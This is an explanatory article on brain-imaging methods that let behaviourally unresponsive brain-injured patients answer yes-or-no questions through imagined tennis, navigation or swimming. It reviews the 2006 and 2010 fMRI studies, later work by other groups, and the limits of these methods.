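# Yes-or-no communication through brain imaging with behaviorally unresponsive patients

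## The patients, and why their answers are sought in the brain

Yes-or-no communication through brain imaging is a way to ask questions of people who cannot speak, gesture or move their eyes on request. The person answers by performing one of two agreed mental tasks, and researchers identify the task from a recording of brain activity. The method grew out of research on disorders of consciousness, the lasting states of absent or reduced awareness that can follow severe brain injury. Researchers first tried it in hospital scanners and later with light sensors, scalp electrodes and electrodes implanted in the brain. Only a small number of patients have answered a question this way.

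### What each patient can and cannot do

Clinicians classify patients after a severe brain injury by whether they are awake and whether their behavior shows awareness. A patient in a coma is not awake. The eyes stay closed, there is no sleep-wake cycle, and the only movements are primitive reflexes. A patient in a vegetative state has regained wakefulness, and the eyes open and close over the day, but the patient does not follow requests, track a face or do anything else that looks deliberate. Many clinicians now prefer the name "unresponsive wakefulness syndrome", which describes what an examiner sees without implying anything about what the patient may be experiencing.

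Patients in the minimally conscious state show signs of awareness, but these come and go. A patient may squeeze a hand when asked in the morning but not in the afternoon. According to the review *Prognostic value of auditory evoked potentials in disorders of consciousness*, the diagnosis requires only one reproducible sign, such as following a simple command, speaking an intelligible word or following a moving object steadily with the eyes. Specialists classify patients as "minimally conscious minus" if their signs involve no language, such as following things with their eyes or reaching for the spot that hurts. Patients who at least sometimes obey commands or say something intelligible are classified as "minimally conscious plus".

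A patient leaves the minimally conscious state by using common objects properly or by correctly answering basic yes-or-no questions about his or her situation. A patient who still has one of these diagnoses therefore cannot, as far as the examiner can tell, give dependable yes-or-no answers at the bedside in speech or gesture.

People with locked-in syndrome are aware and can think, but an injury has cut the connection between the brain and nearly all the muscles. Some eye movement usually survives, and many patients use it to communicate, by looking up for "yes" or by blinking at letters as someone reads out the alphabet. *Disorders of consciousness*, a reference article from the American Academy of Physical Medicine and Rehabilitation (AAPM&R), notes that locked-in syndrome is not a disorder of consciousness, though doctors often mistake it for one because all four limbs and most of the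 face are paralyzed. In the completely locked-in state, patients have also lost useful eye movement. This can happen late in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles.

A completely locked-in person and a vegetative patient can look much the same at the bedside, but their histories differ. With ALS, family and doctors have watched the paralysis advance in someone who was communicating until recently, so they have good reason to think the person is still aware. After a severe brain injury they have no such reason, and must establish awareness before an answer can mean anything.

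### Why a bedside examination misses people

In Scientific American's *Brain scan allows unconscious patient to communicate*, the neuroscientist Adrian Owen called the vegetative state "a diagnosis made on lack of evidence". The examiner asks for a movement, sees none, and infers that the patient did not understand the request. But a patient can understand and be unable to move. A breathing tube in the neck prevents speech, and arousal fluctuates, so the examiner may have come when the patient was less alert. Even when the patient moves, the examiner has to judge whether the movement was intentional. *Questioning the dichotomy between vegetative state and minimally conscious state* notes that the line between the two diagnoses depends on that judgment.

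People usually quote an error rate of about 40% for diagnoses of the vegetative state. Schnakers, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues (2009), in *Diagnostic accuracy of the vegetative and minimally conscious state*, studied 103 patients in Belgian hospitals and rehabilitation centers. The treating team first gave its consensus diagnosis, based on daily observation. A researcher then examined the patient once with the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, a standardized test of hearing, vision, movement, speech, communication and arousal. A response counts only if the patient repeats it; for example, the patient has to follow a verbal order correctly on three trials out of four. The teams had diagnosed 44 patients as vegetative, but 18 of them (41%) were minimally conscious according to the scale. Earlier studies had found error rates of 37 to 43%.

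The teams had overlooked that eight of the 18 patients could fix their gaze on something or follow it, and that another four could obey a verbal order. Misdiagnosis was more common among long-term patients (14 of 29) than among recent ones (4 of 15). The researchers knew the team's diagnosis before they examined each patient, which may have inclined them to find what others had missed. Schnakers and colleagues concede this weakness but argue that requiring repeated responses limits the bias.

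The 40% figure measures the gap between informal and careful bedside examinations, neither of which involved a brain scan. A hospital could close much of that gap by using the scale. The figure does not estimate how many patients are aware but show no behavioral sign of it. A better bedside test is of little use for those patients, because every item on it requires them to move a muscle.

Researchers have given this group 25 different labels. In *Consensus on covert awareness*, Schnakers, Overbeek and colleagues (2025) polled an international panel of specialists, and 87% of those who answered the final question on names backed "covert awareness". Here the term means awareness that researchers infer from brain activity when behavior does not show it. "Cognitive motor dissociation" is the narrower clinical term for patients whose brain activity shows that they are following commands but whose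 behavior does not.

### Three ways of recording the brain

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. A region that works harder receives more oxygen-rich blood, and the oxygen slightly changes how the blood behaves in a magnetic field. A scanner can locate that change to within a few millimeters, even deep in the brain. But the blood's response to a brief burst of activity takes about five seconds to peak, so experimenters typically ask patients to keep up the same mental task for half a minute at a time. The patient also has to travel to the scanner, lie flat and keep still, and cannot have certain metal implants.

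Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) uses light to measure much the same blood changes. Sources on the scalp shine near-infrared light through the skull, and detectors nearby measure how much comes back. Oxygen-rich and oxygen-poor blood absorb the light differently, so changes in the returning light reflect changes in blood oxygen. fNIRS has the same delay of several seconds, and its light reaches only the outer layer of the brain. Its advantage is that the equipment, a cap and a box, can be used at the bedside.

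Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages through electrodes on the scalp. The voltages come from large groups of nerve cells acting together, and they follow the cells' activity within milliseconds. But the skull blurs the signal, making it hard to tell where in the brain it arose, and a clenched jaw or a blink can mask it. Getting an answer can still be slow, because each response is small relative to the background signal and the analysis usually has to combine many responses.

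EEG can be used at the bedside, even in intensive care. In October 2026, Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *A Brain-Computer Interface May Give Unresponsive ICU Patients a Voice* described unresponsive ICU patients who raised and lowered the frequency of a beeping tone through scalp electrodes connected to a computer. The patients did not yet answer questions this way, and Jan Claassen, the neurologist who led the work, calls it "only a first step".

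### Tennis, and walking through the house

This research began with fMRI. In 2006 Owen, then in Cambridge, and his colleagues reported on a young woman whom doctors had diagnosed as vegetative. In the scanner, they told her to imagine playing tennis for 30 seconds and then to relax. At other times they told her to imagine walking through the rooms of her house. They repeated the tasks several times.

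The two tasks were a sensible choice because they engage different parts of the brain. Imagining a tennis stroke activates the supplementary motor area, near the top of the brain, which helps prepare and imagine movements. Imagining a walk through a house activates the parahippocampal gyrus, on the brain's underside, which is active when people find their way around a real or imaginary place, along with two regions further up. The woman's brain showed the right pattern for each task. *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"* (Owen, Coleman and colleagues, 2007) describes her activity as statistically indistinguishable from that of 12 healthy volunteers and adds that it lasted until the cue to rest. Whether such imagery proves awareness is disputed. Critics suggested that the words "tennis" and "house" had triggered the activity automatically. Owen and colleagues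 replied that automatic responses to words fade within seconds, and that a volunteer who heard the words in ordinary sentences, without instructions, showed no such sustained activity.

She was also only one patient, and perhaps an unusual one. The neurologist Lionel Naccache, quoted in The Psychologist at the time, warned against generalizing from her to most vegetative patients, who typically have massive brain damage, because she had relatively few lesions.

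Larger studies have since found other patients like her. *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) reports pooled results from 353 adults tested with fMRI, EEG or both at six centers in several countries. Of the 241 who followed no command at the bedside, 60 (25%) followed one in their brain activity. About half of those 60 were classed as minimally conscious minus, meaning they showed some signs of awareness. Among patients in a coma or vegetative state, the published percentages work out at roughly one in five, not the "one in four vegetative patients" often quoted from this study.

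Even that figure can't be taken as the rate among patients in general, because the long-term patients had survived and reached a specialized research center, and the share varied from 2% at one site to 45% at another. The two recording methods also agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance. Bodien and colleagues suggest that awareness may have fluctuated between sessions, or that fMRI and EEG detect somewhat different things.

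### From a question to an answer

The 2006 scan could show only that the woman had followed commands, because the researchers chose the task every time. They said "tennis" and looked for the tennis pattern, so she had no opportunity to tell them anything they did not already know. To get an answer, researchers have to let the patient choose the task and then identify the choice from the recording. A team first did this with a patient in a study published in 2010.

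Handing over the choice makes the process longer. Between a spoken question and an answer that somebody can act on, seven things have to go right:

1. The patient hears the question. Brain injury can damage hearing, and a patient who has drifted off hears nothing.
2. The patient understands it. This takes language, and enough memory to hold on to the question and to the rule for answering, such as which task stands for "yes".
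3. The patient chooses an answer. For "Is your name Thomas?" that means recalling a fact. For "Do you want to go on with this treatment?" it means a good deal more.
4. The patient performs the matching mental task, starting on cue and keeping it up, often for half a minute and several times over.
5. The equipment records the resulting change in the brain, provided that the patient lies still enough and the change is large enough to stand out.
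6. An analysis classifies the recording as one task or the other, or as neither.
7. Somebody interprets the result. The analysis delivers "this looks like tennis", and a person has to decide whether that amounts to "yes, I am in pain".

The imagery task is mentally demanding. In *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, the philosopher Graham (2021) writes that even without a question attached, it requires sustained attention, language comprehension, selecting between responses, deciding to comply and carrying the task out, and working memory. Squeezing a hand takes only a second and relies much less on these abilities.

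That probably explains a result from Bodien and colleagues. They also tested 112 patients who did respond to commands at the bedside, and only 43 of them (38%) produced a detectable response on fMRI or EEG. The tests missed the other 69 partly because the centers made their analyses strict to avoid false positives. Some healthy volunteers also fail the same tests. The lack of a detectable response is therefore little reason to conclude that a patient is unaware. The cause may be the patient's hearing, memory or stamina, the equipment, or the statistics, and the recording alone is not enough to tell which.

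Other failures are harder to notice because they produce what looks like an answer. A patient who mishears the question, or mixes up which task means "yes", can produce a strong, clean signal for the wrong reply. An analysis can also mistake noise for the brain activity of a patient imagining tennis.

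## How imagined tennis and walking became yes and no: the 2010 fMRI study

In the 2006 scan, the researchers named the task and the patient performed it. Four years later, research groups in Cambridge and Liège, Belgium, kept the same two tasks but let the patient choose between them. In *Willful modulation of brain activity in disorders of consciousness*, Monti, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues (2010) asked how many patients with a disorder of consciousness could change their brain activity on command, and whether a patient who could do so might use the ability to answer questions. They scanned 54 patients, 23 diagnosed as vegetative and 31 as minimally conscious. They also scanned 16 healthy volunteers to try the code first on people with undamaged brains.

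### A template for each task

Before asking any questions, the team needed to know what brain activity each task produced in each person. Each participant therefore began with two localizer scans, one for each task. *Evaluation de la perception consciente chez des patients non communicatifs* (Vanhaudenhuyse, 2010), a doctoral thesis by one of the study's two lead authors, describes the simple instructions. The patient was to imagine the movements of his or her own body during a game for the tennis task, and the details of the route from the front door to the bedroom door for the house task.

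Each localizer scan lasted five minutes, with five cycles of 30 seconds of rest and 30 seconds of imagery. The word "tennis" or "navigation" signaled participants to start imagining, and "relax" signaled them to stop.

The repetition matters because the fMRI signal drifts over time and jumps when the person swallows or shifts in the scanner. A single rise after the word "tennis" could be a coincidence, but that is much less likely if the signal rises after the word five times, stays up for the half-minute and fades each time after "relax".

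The team compared imagery periods with rest periods at every point in the brain. A scan covers many thousands of points, so if each one has a 5% chance of looking active by luck, a great many will. In their commentary *Functional Brain Imaging in the Clinical Assessment of Consciousness*, the San Diego neurologists Rafii and Brewer (2010) note that the team corrected the usual 5% threshold for the number of comparisons across the whole brain.

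*Electrophysiological and Neuroimaging Studies*, a later review, reports that earlier work had compared imagining tennis and walking with imagining faces and rehearsing a song in one's head. Tennis and walking gave the most distinct patterns of brain activity, and the patterns had to be distinct for researchers to tell a yes from a no.

The two patterns still overlapped in the patient who went on to answer questions. Imagining tennis activated only the supplementary motor area. Imagining the house activated the parahippocampal gyrus and also the supplementary motor area, perhaps because imagining a walk involves imagining movement. The researchers therefore had to look at both regions, since activity in the supplementary motor area was not enough to identify tennis.

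### Five patients out of 54

Five patients produced brain activity that matched the tasks. The supplementary motor area responded during tennis imagery in all five, and the parahippocampal gyrus responded during house imagery in four. In the fifth patient, the scanner detected only tennis imagery, which is enough to show command following but not enough for a code that uses one task for "yes" and the other for "no".

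Four of the five patients who succeeded came from the 23 with a vegetative diagnosis (17%), and one came from the 31 with a minimally conscious diagnosis (3%). One would expect the reverse, since patients in the minimally conscious state have already shown some sign of awareness. With only five successes, though, a split this lopsided could easily arise by chance, so it is poor evidence that vegetative patients do better at the task.

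According to Vanhaudenhuyse, the four patients behind the 17% figure included the woman from the 2006 report, whose ability the researchers already knew about. Without her, the figure is 3 of 22, or 14%. In *Cogito Ergo Sum by MRI*, the editorial published with the study, the neurologist Allan Ropper observed that very few patients responded even though the group was preselected. All five who responded had traumatic injuries, such as those from road accidents. None of the patients with other kinds of brain damage, such as from lack of oxygen after a cardiac arrest, responded.

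After the scans identified these patients, clinicians thoroughly re-examined them at the bedside and found some behavioral sign of awareness in two of the four with a vegetative diagnosis. The other two still showed none, although the examiners knew the scan results and tested them repeatedly. These two, neither of whom was the patient who answered questions, are the study's best evidence that even the most careful bedside examination will miss some aware patients.

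The remaining 49 patients showed no significant change during either task. Monti and colleagues do not conclude from this that they were unaware.

### One neutral word

The question scans alternated imagery and rest on the same schedule as before. Imagining tennis meant "yes" and imagining walking through the house meant "no". The researchers asked one question per scan, and the person answered by performing the chosen task repeatedly over five minutes.

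The person now heard the cue "answer" instead of "tennis" or "navigation", and then "relax" for the rest periods. The word "answer" has nothing to do with sport or houses, and it was the same whichever reply the person had in mind. If the scan then showed the tennis pattern after one question and the house pattern after another, the difference had to come from what the person had heard in the question and decided to reply.

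The questions were about the person's own life, such as the names of relatives. Vanhaudenhuyse stresses that the experimenters did not know the correct answers. This protects against a common problem in such research, where people who know the right answer tend to find it in ambiguous data.

The team first tested the procedure on 16 healthy volunteers, who each answered three questions. One volunteer answered "yes" to "Do you have any brothers?" and "no" to "Do you have any sisters?". The team read all 48 answers correctly. This shows that the procedure works when the person is healthy, attentive and practiced at following instructions, but it is little evidence of how often it would work after a severe brain injury.

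### From a scan to a word

The researchers read an answer by comparing the question scan with the same person's two localizer scans. They made the comparison numerically because viewers can disagree about whether two colored brain maps look alike.

The calculation starts from the timetable. If a region is active during imagery but not during rest, its signal should rise a few seconds after each "answer", stay high for about half a minute and fall after each "relax". A regression coefficient measures how strongly the real signal follows this predicted curve. A larger coefficient means that the region's activity rose and fell with the imagery, and one near zero means that it did not.

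Monti and colleagues therefore reduced each scan to two numbers, one for the supplementary motor area and one for the parahippocampal gyrus. They then scored how closely the pair from a question scan matched the pair from each localizer, and took the closer match as the answer.

Some invented numbers show why both regions are necessary:

| Scan | Supplementary motor area | Parahippocampal gyrus |
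|---|---|---|
| Tennis localizer | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| House localizer | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Question scan | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The question scan is close to the house localizer on both measures, so the answer is "no". Someone who checked only for activity in the supplementary motor area would have seen 0.9 and reported "yes".

Comparing each answer with the person's own localizer scans has another advantage. Brain injury can shift or weaken activity, so a patient's tennis pattern may not look much like a healthy volunteer's. The answers can still be read as long as the patient's two tasks produce patterns that differ from each other and look the same from one scan to the next.

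### "Is your father's name Alexander?"

Of the five patients who had responded to the imagery instructions, the researchers ran the question scans with only one, a man listed in the study as Patient 23. It is unknown how many of the other four could have answered. The abstract's wording, that one patient "was able to use our technique", can leave the impression that the other 53 tried and failed.

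Two of his six questions were about his father's name. The published names are substitutes to protect his privacy. The first question was "Is your father's name Alexander?", and the correct answer was "yes". To answer correctly, he had to understand the sentence, recall his father's name, compare it with the one he had heard, and remember that "yes" meant tennis. Then, each time he heard "answer", he had to imagine playing until he heard "relax". The scan showed activity in the supplementary motor area alone. This matched his tennis localizer, so the researchers read the answer as "yes".

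In another scan, the researchers asked him, "Is your father's name Thomas?" Both the parahippocampal gyrus and the supplementary motor area were active, as in his house localizer, and the researchers read this as "no", which was also correct.

The researchers saw a pattern of brain activity that the patient had produced on purpose, and they used an agreed rule to interpret it as "yes" or "no." They could not see him remembering, and nothing in either scan concerned fathers or names. Rafii and Brewer compare the brain activity to a lever that the patient could pull to communicate. This is far from mind reading, and it has the ethical merit that a patient who does not want to answer can choose not to produce the pattern.

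The two questions also work well as a pair because one should be answered "yes" and the other "no". A patient who always imagined tennis would have got the Alexander question right and the Thomas question wrong, and an analysis biased toward "yes" would have given the same result.

For five of the six questions, the pattern was clear and the answer was correct. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely guessing would be to produce five correct answers.

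### The answer nobody could read

The last question of the session produced almost no activity in either region, so the scan matched neither the yes pattern nor the no pattern.

The researchers could not tell why the scan was blank. Monti and colleagues suggest that he may have fallen asleep, not heard the question, chosen not to answer, or lost consciousness. Vanhaudenhuyse adds that he may not have understood the question. Tiredness is an obvious possibility. If every scan ran for the standard five minutes, he had already spent about 35 minutes switching between imagery and rest, counting the two localizers. But this is a guess, and the scan would look the same if he no longer wanted to answer questions.

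Monti and colleagues report that his answers were 100% accurate on the five questions with a usable response. Others say he answered five of six questions correctly, which is true but can suggest that he got one wrong. A family wanting to ask him something would need to know both that every answer the researchers could read was right and that they got no answer on one attempt in six.

The blank scan also shows a strength of the code. Both answers require mental effort, so researchers can distinguish a "no" from a lack of response. If they had used tennis for "yes" and rest for "no", a sleeping patient would have appeared to answer "no" to every question.

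The protection works only if the analysis can return neither "yes" nor "no". With the invented numbers, a blank scan might have a value of 0.1 in each region, which is far from both localizers but slightly closer to the house. A program that had to choose between them would report "no", and that result would look the same on a screen as a patient's deliberate answer.

### Was he in a vegetative state?

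News reports commonly described the result as a vegetative patient answering questions. The man did have that diagnosis when he arrived in Liège. Doctors had made it 17 months after his accident and confirmed it at three and a half years. His earlier evaluations included a month-long assessment by a specialized team.

He came to Liège five years after the accident for a week of tests, including the scan. Examiners also retested him at the bedside that week and found signs of awareness that fluctuated greatly but were reproducible, which put him in the minimally conscious state. So when he gave his answers, he was no longer vegetative by the ordinary behavioral criteria.

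Even specialists such as Rafii and Brewer mistakenly write that he answered "despite being unable to show any signs of consciousness at the bedside". That description is true of two other patients in the study.

It is unclear when the patient became aware. He may have been vegetative at 17 months and at three and a half years, as his doctors thought, and recovered some awareness later. Or he may have been aware all along but unable to make a movement that showed it. The earlier assessments relied on behavior alone, so the records would look the same either way. Vanhaudenhuyse hesitates to call the old diagnosis a mistake, which seems fair to the doctors, because the patient had met none of the criteria for a higher one.

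Given the correction, the scan was not needed to show that this man was aware, since a careful bedside examination could show it. But despite considerable effort, the examiners could not get dependable communication from him by speech or gesture. In the scanner, he answered five factual questions correctly. If he had given the same answers by nodding, his doctors would have had reason to ask whether he had left the minimally conscious state, since correctly answering basic yes-or-no questions is one way a patient can show this.

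The case is therefore stronger evidence about communication than about hidden awareness. It shows that a patient whose behavior reveals only a little awareness can still understand a question, recall a fact and choose a reply. For the patients who remained entirely unresponsive, the study shows only command following.

### Could the activity have been automatic?

In his editorial, Ropper revived critics' objection to the 2006 scan. He cited the neurologists Nachev and Husain, who had proposed comparing "imagine playing tennis" with "do not imagine playing tennis". If the word "tennis" alone triggers the activity, both instructions should produce it.

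For the localizer scans, the researchers had the same replies as before, which make an automatic reaction unlikely but do not strictly exclude it.

The question scans are much harder to explain as automatic reactions to words. Neither "tennis" nor "house" occurred in the cue or in the question about the man's father, and the same word, "answer", led to different patterns on different scans. This is in some ways a better control than the one Nachev and Husain had asked for, because an instruction not to imagine tennis still makes the listener think of tennis. The objection would hold only if "Is your father's name Thomas?" automatically set off half a minute of imagined walking, five times in a row, in a man whose father has another name. Ropper himself thought the evidence for "true communication" in this one patient more persuasive.

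That defense applies only to him. The four patients whom nobody questioned had responded to instructions that named the task, so the case for them still depends on where the brain activity occurred and how long it lasted.

### How much of a mind does an answer reveal?

Ropper raised a broader concern, writing that activity in the cortex is no evidence of a stream of thought, of memory, self-awareness or reflection, or of anxiety and despair about one's situation. He argued that doctors can't be certain a person is sentient, let alone competent, without judging the quality of that person's inner life.

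Monti and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They argue that success at the tasks confirms that the patient had intact language comprehension, working memory, decision making and executive function (the planning and control of one's own actions), and must have been aware.

Both claims seem to overreach for Patient 23. He recalled his father's name and kept a rule in mind for minutes at a time, which is hard to explain without memory. Ropper's list is more convincing for the patients who only followed instructions. But "intact" seems too strong for abilities that were only sufficient for the task. A man can know his father's name and still be unable to follow a conversation or to remember tomorrow what he said today. Nobody asked Patient 23 about despair, so his answers are no evidence for or against it.

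### A poor communication device

Some critics accepted that the man had communicated but doubted that fMRI was a sensible way to do it. Rafii and Brewer called fMRI "an extremely poor communication device" even under ideal circumstances.

One difficulty is that patients who move in the scanner disrupt the images, and those with severe brain injuries cannot reliably keep still on request. The only remedy in the study is to repeat the imagery.

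Hearing is another difficulty. Scanners are loud, and the experimenter can turn up the sound until a healthy volunteer confirms that it is audible, but an unresponsive patient can't confirm this. The localizers help more than Rafii and Brewer allow, because a patient who starts imagining tennis at the word "tennis" has evidently heard it. Still, one familiar word is easier to make out than a whole question, and a patient who heard well at the start may be drowsy later.

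They also warn that a slight misunderstanding of the instructions can make the data misleading or impossible to interpret. Patient 23 is very unlikely to have mixed up the code, because he would then have got all five answers wrong. Researchers can make this check only when they already know the correct answers, so it isn't available when they ask something only the patient knows.

Their most serious reason is that other, less experienced hospitals could get the results wrong. Most fMRI experiments pool data from a dozen or more people because a single person's data are so noisy. The Cambridge and Liège groups had spent years making the method dependable in individuals, mainly healthy ones. On a noisier scanner, the same statistical threshold could let through more false activity, and some of it could by chance fall in one of the two regions. The localizer method reduces this risk but doesn't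 remove it, since the false activity would also have to resemble one of the patient's own templates. The concern was practical, because families had already asked Rafii, Brewer and their colleagues for the test. These included families of patients with injuries from various causes, although every responder in the study had a traumatic injury.

*Detecting Brain Activity Following a Verbal Command*, a 2019 paper, also objects that the method relies on two demanding mental tasks, which severely injured patients may find difficult and tiring. The blank sixth scan is consistent with this objection but doesn't prove it. According to the review mentioned earlier, later work found that healthy people did better with imagined tennis, while imagined hand squeezing detected command following more accurately in patients. The researchers may have chosen a task that suited the volunteers on whom they had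 developed the method.

The NESS (2010), a blog that discussed the study the week it appeared, pointed out that an fMRI machine costs millions of dollars, cannot be moved to the patient and requires an elaborate procedure. The blog concluded that the method might work for one conversation, or for very rare ones, but not for routine use.

Vanhaudenhuyse concedes that the method is hard to use in daily life and describes work on portable systems. In one of the more unusual approaches, a healthy volunteer imagined the taste of lemon for "yes" and of milk for "no", for two minutes each, and the change in the acidity of the volunteer's saliva gave the answer. Rafii and Brewer suggested trying other simple signals, such as the electrical changes in the skin that accompany sweating, on the patients whom fMRI had shown could answer. This was a good suggestion, because researchers can test cheaper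 methods with these patients and judge the results against the scans.

### Whether anyone asked him again

The 2010 accounts of the case describe six questions in a single scanning session. They mention no later session with Patient 23, and it is unclear whether anyone questioned him again. When the study appeared, BioEdge quoted Laureys as saying that the scans had been "the only viable method" for the man to communicate since his accident. In their closing paragraphs, Monti and colleagues suggest that doctors could ask patients whether they are in pain and use the answer to decide about painkillers, but the published examples of what they asked Patient 23 are about his family.

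## Why following a command is easier than answering a question

By 2015, researchers had found 34 behaviorally unresponsive patients who could follow a command by imagining a movement. Another 34 had shown covert awareness in other ways, such as attending to particular sounds or pictures or trying to move. Only three patients with disorders of consciousness had answered yes-or-no questions accurately in a scanner. *The dissociation between command following and communication in disorders of consciousness* (Osborne, Owen and Fernández-Espejo, 2015) gives these counts and states that most patients who can follow commands in this way cannot use the ability to communicate.

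The counts exaggerate the gap somewhat, because researchers did not put questions to everyone who followed a command. In the 2010 study, they questioned only one of the five patients who did. But a similar gap appears at the bedside, without a scanner. Osborne and colleagues cite a study of 52 minimally conscious patients in which 33% followed commands and only 19% gave yes-or-no responses, none of them reliable. Among patients more than a year past their injury, 17% followed commands and none communicated. So at least part of the difficulty seems to come from answering itself.

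### What the patient has to supply

The neutral cue "answer" guards against automatic reactions, but it also makes the task harder for the patient. If a patient's attention drifts during a localizer scan, they hear "tennis" again at the start of the next period and can resume the task. During a question scan, they hear only "answer" and have to remember the question, their reply and the image that stands for that reply.

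Both kinds of scan first require the patient to hear, so a completely deaf patient fails both. Partial hearing loss could explain why someone passes the command scan but fails the question scan, because the familiar cue "tennis" is easier to make out than a name in a question.

Aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, can also make questions harder than commands. Some people with aphasia understand familiar single words but cannot follow a sentence, and they might still be able to imagine tennis when asked. Following a command still requires some language. *Reappearance of Command-Following Is Associated With the Recovery of Language* (Aubinet, Panda and colleagues, 2019) followed several patients over time and linked the return of command following to recovery in the brain's language networks. A brain response to speech doesn't show whether the patient understood it. The review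 *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* distinguishes patients who follow commands from patients whose recordings show language processing but no evidence that the processing is conscious.

Recalling a fact and remembering the code for answering use different kinds of memory, and brain injury can damage one without the other. People with severe amnesia often keep old knowledge, such as a parent's name, but fail to retain anything new. Such a patient could know the answer but forget that imagining tennis means "yes". Questions about events since the injury are riskier still, because the patient may never have formed memories of them.

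To answer, the patient then has to choose one image, hold back the other and start imagining. Damage to the front of the brain can leave a person able to act when told exactly what to do but slow to start anything without that prompt. It can also make a person repeat the last response. A patient who has just imagined tennis to answer "yes" may go on imagining it whatever the next question is.

Finally, the patient has to keep up the imagery through the whole scan. Fatigue and fluctuating arousal can disrupt any scan, but they are a bigger problem for the questions, because the researchers run the localizers first to collect the template. The patient may be tired by the time the harder task of answering begins.

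A patient with no single severe impairment could still answer unreliably, because small weaknesses at each step reduce the chance of completing them all. For example, if a patient manages each of six steps 90% of the time and the failures are independent, the patient completes all six only 53% of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). These numbers are invented, and real failures are not independent, since drowsiness affects every step at once.

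Clinicians would ideally test each ability before the scan. Aubinet, Murphy and colleagues (2018), in *Brain, Behavior, and Cognitive Interplay in Disorders of Consciousness*, point out that patients' multiple impairments interfere with such tests at the bedside. They describe five patients and a newer test, the Cognitive Assessment by Visual Election, in which patients choose by looking. It could show whether a patient recognizes words, for example, but it requires patients to direct their gaze, which those most in need of a scanner usually cannot do.

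### Swimming, a question and a playing card

Bardin, Fins and colleagues at Weill Cornell Medical College in New York built a test that became harder in stages. In *Dissociations between behavioural and functional magnetic resonance imaging-based evaluations of cognitive function* (2011), they studied seven patients with severe brain injuries and 14 healthy volunteers. The patients ranged from minimally conscious to locked-in, so some could already communicate. This is a strength of the study because the researchers could compare what these patients did in the scanner with what they did by voice or gesture.

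NewYork-Presbyterian's *Brain Imaging Provides Window Into Consciousness* (2011), the hospital's account of the work, counts six patients, not seven, and describes three stages. First, the patients had to imagine swimming and stop when told. The healthy volunteers imagined a favorite sport. Second, those who succeeded heard a simple question with two possible answers and used the same imagery to pick one. Third, they saw a face card and had to respond when they heard its face or suit in a series of options.

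This code differs from the one in the 2010 study because the patient uses only one image and answers by when they produce it. The patient does not have to remember that tennis means "yes", but must wait through the wrong options without responding and start promptly at the right one.

The healthy volunteers all responded consistently and answered accurately. Three patients passed the first stage and went on to the questions, but the researchers could not interpret their answers with confidence. The senior investigator, physicist Henning Voss, said that the team "could not unambiguously establish communication".

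One of the patients could imagine swimming on command but could not use this imagery to answer questions, although he communicated accurately with gestures. Had he been unable to gesture, the scans would have suggested that he could obey but not answer. Yet he evidently understood questions, knew facts and could choose a reply. The failure must have come from the imagery code, the conditions in the scanner or the reading of the scan. Patients who cannot gesture could be misjudged in the same way.

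Another patient could speak but failed even the first stage. A third could imagine swimming on command, but the pattern of brain activity varied greatly between sessions. This is a problem for any method that relies on a template, because a localizer from one session may not help interpret answers from a later one.

Some patients who could speak or gesture still failed the imagery tasks. According to Osborne and colleagues, Bardin's group suggested that imagery is cognitively demanding and these patients may not have had the resources for it. Osborne and colleagues also suggest a simpler explanation. About 15% of healthy, conscious volunteers show no reliable activity in imagery tasks either, so the scans may have missed patients who were doing what the researchers had asked. The two explanations are hard to separate in a patient, and both could be true. With seven patients, the study cannot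 show how common either problem is, but it does show that someone can fail in the scanner and still be able to communicate.

### The patient who seemed to pick the next answer

The group went back to the results of one patient, a 25-year-old woman who had had a stroke, because they were odd. According to NewYork-Presbyterian's *New Imaging Methods Show Challenges of Identifying Cognitive Abilities* (2012), she was the only patient in the first study who seemed able to use the fMRI signal to communicate, but she consistently appeared to choose the option just after the correct one.

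For example, a patient might see the queen of diamonds. A voice then names clubs, diamonds, hearts and spades, pausing after each for a response. The patient recognizes diamonds and starts to imagine swimming, but so late that the signal rises during the pause for hearts. The researchers wrongly conclude that the answer is hearts, though the patient had the right card in mind.

Jonathan Bardin, who led the work, gave two possible reasons for such a delay. She may have been working on the problem more slowly, or the stroke may have disturbed her blood flow, so that the fMRI signal lagged behind nerve cell activity. Her scans from the first stage could help tell these apart, because a slow blood response should delay the signal there too, whereas slow thinking about the question should not.

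The first analysis focused on the supplementary motor area. In the second, the group used a computer to search the whole brain for any pattern that recurred from one scan to the next, because other regions may take over a function after severe damage. They concluded that she had consistently tried to answer both questions, but did so late.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than a correct answer would have been. The researchers thought of the delay after they had seen the results. A person can be consistently wrong in several ways on a question with several options, and someone looking for an explanation might have found one for a different pattern too. The researchers also warned that the computer method is sensitive to noise and can produce false positives, and advised using it only when the standard analysis has already found a signal. Bardin claimed only that "we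 think this patient was trying to communicate".

A new scan with the suits in a different order could have tested whether the patient had mistaken the card for a heart or was responding late. A patient who had mistaken the card would still pick hearts, while one who was late would seem to pick whichever suit followed diamonds. A longer pause after each option might keep a late response from being counted as a choice of the next one.

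### What choosing adds in a healthy brain

Osborne and colleagues at the University of Western Ontario wanted to know how brain activity differs when a person chooses an action instead of following an instruction. They scanned 15 healthy volunteers aged 19 to 29, who lay with the right forearm across the body. The volunteers made or imagined two movements, sliding the forearm forward and back or lifting and lowering it. Each 20-second block contained six movements.

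In the command blocks, a voice named each movement, "slide" or "lift". In the choice blocks, it said only "go", and the volunteer chose between them. Similarly, the cue "tennis" tells a patient what to imagine, while "answer" leaves the patient to choose. A camera above each volunteer showed that the arm moved in the movement blocks and stayed still in the imagery blocks.

All 15 volunteers reported doing the imagery correctly, but only 13 showed significant activity in the supplementary motor area, even with a threshold that was not corrected for testing many points in the brain. The researchers excluded the other two and compared obeying with choosing by averaging across the remaining 13. They did not count how many volunteers they could detect doing each, so the study does not show how many people a scanner could detect following a command but not answering a question.

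Choosing produced more activity than obeying in several frontal and parietal regions. These included the middle frontal gyrus, which helps keep information in mind, and the pre-supplementary motor area, which helps select among actions. Obeying produced more activity in the hearing regions, probably because the volunteers heard more varied words when obeying.

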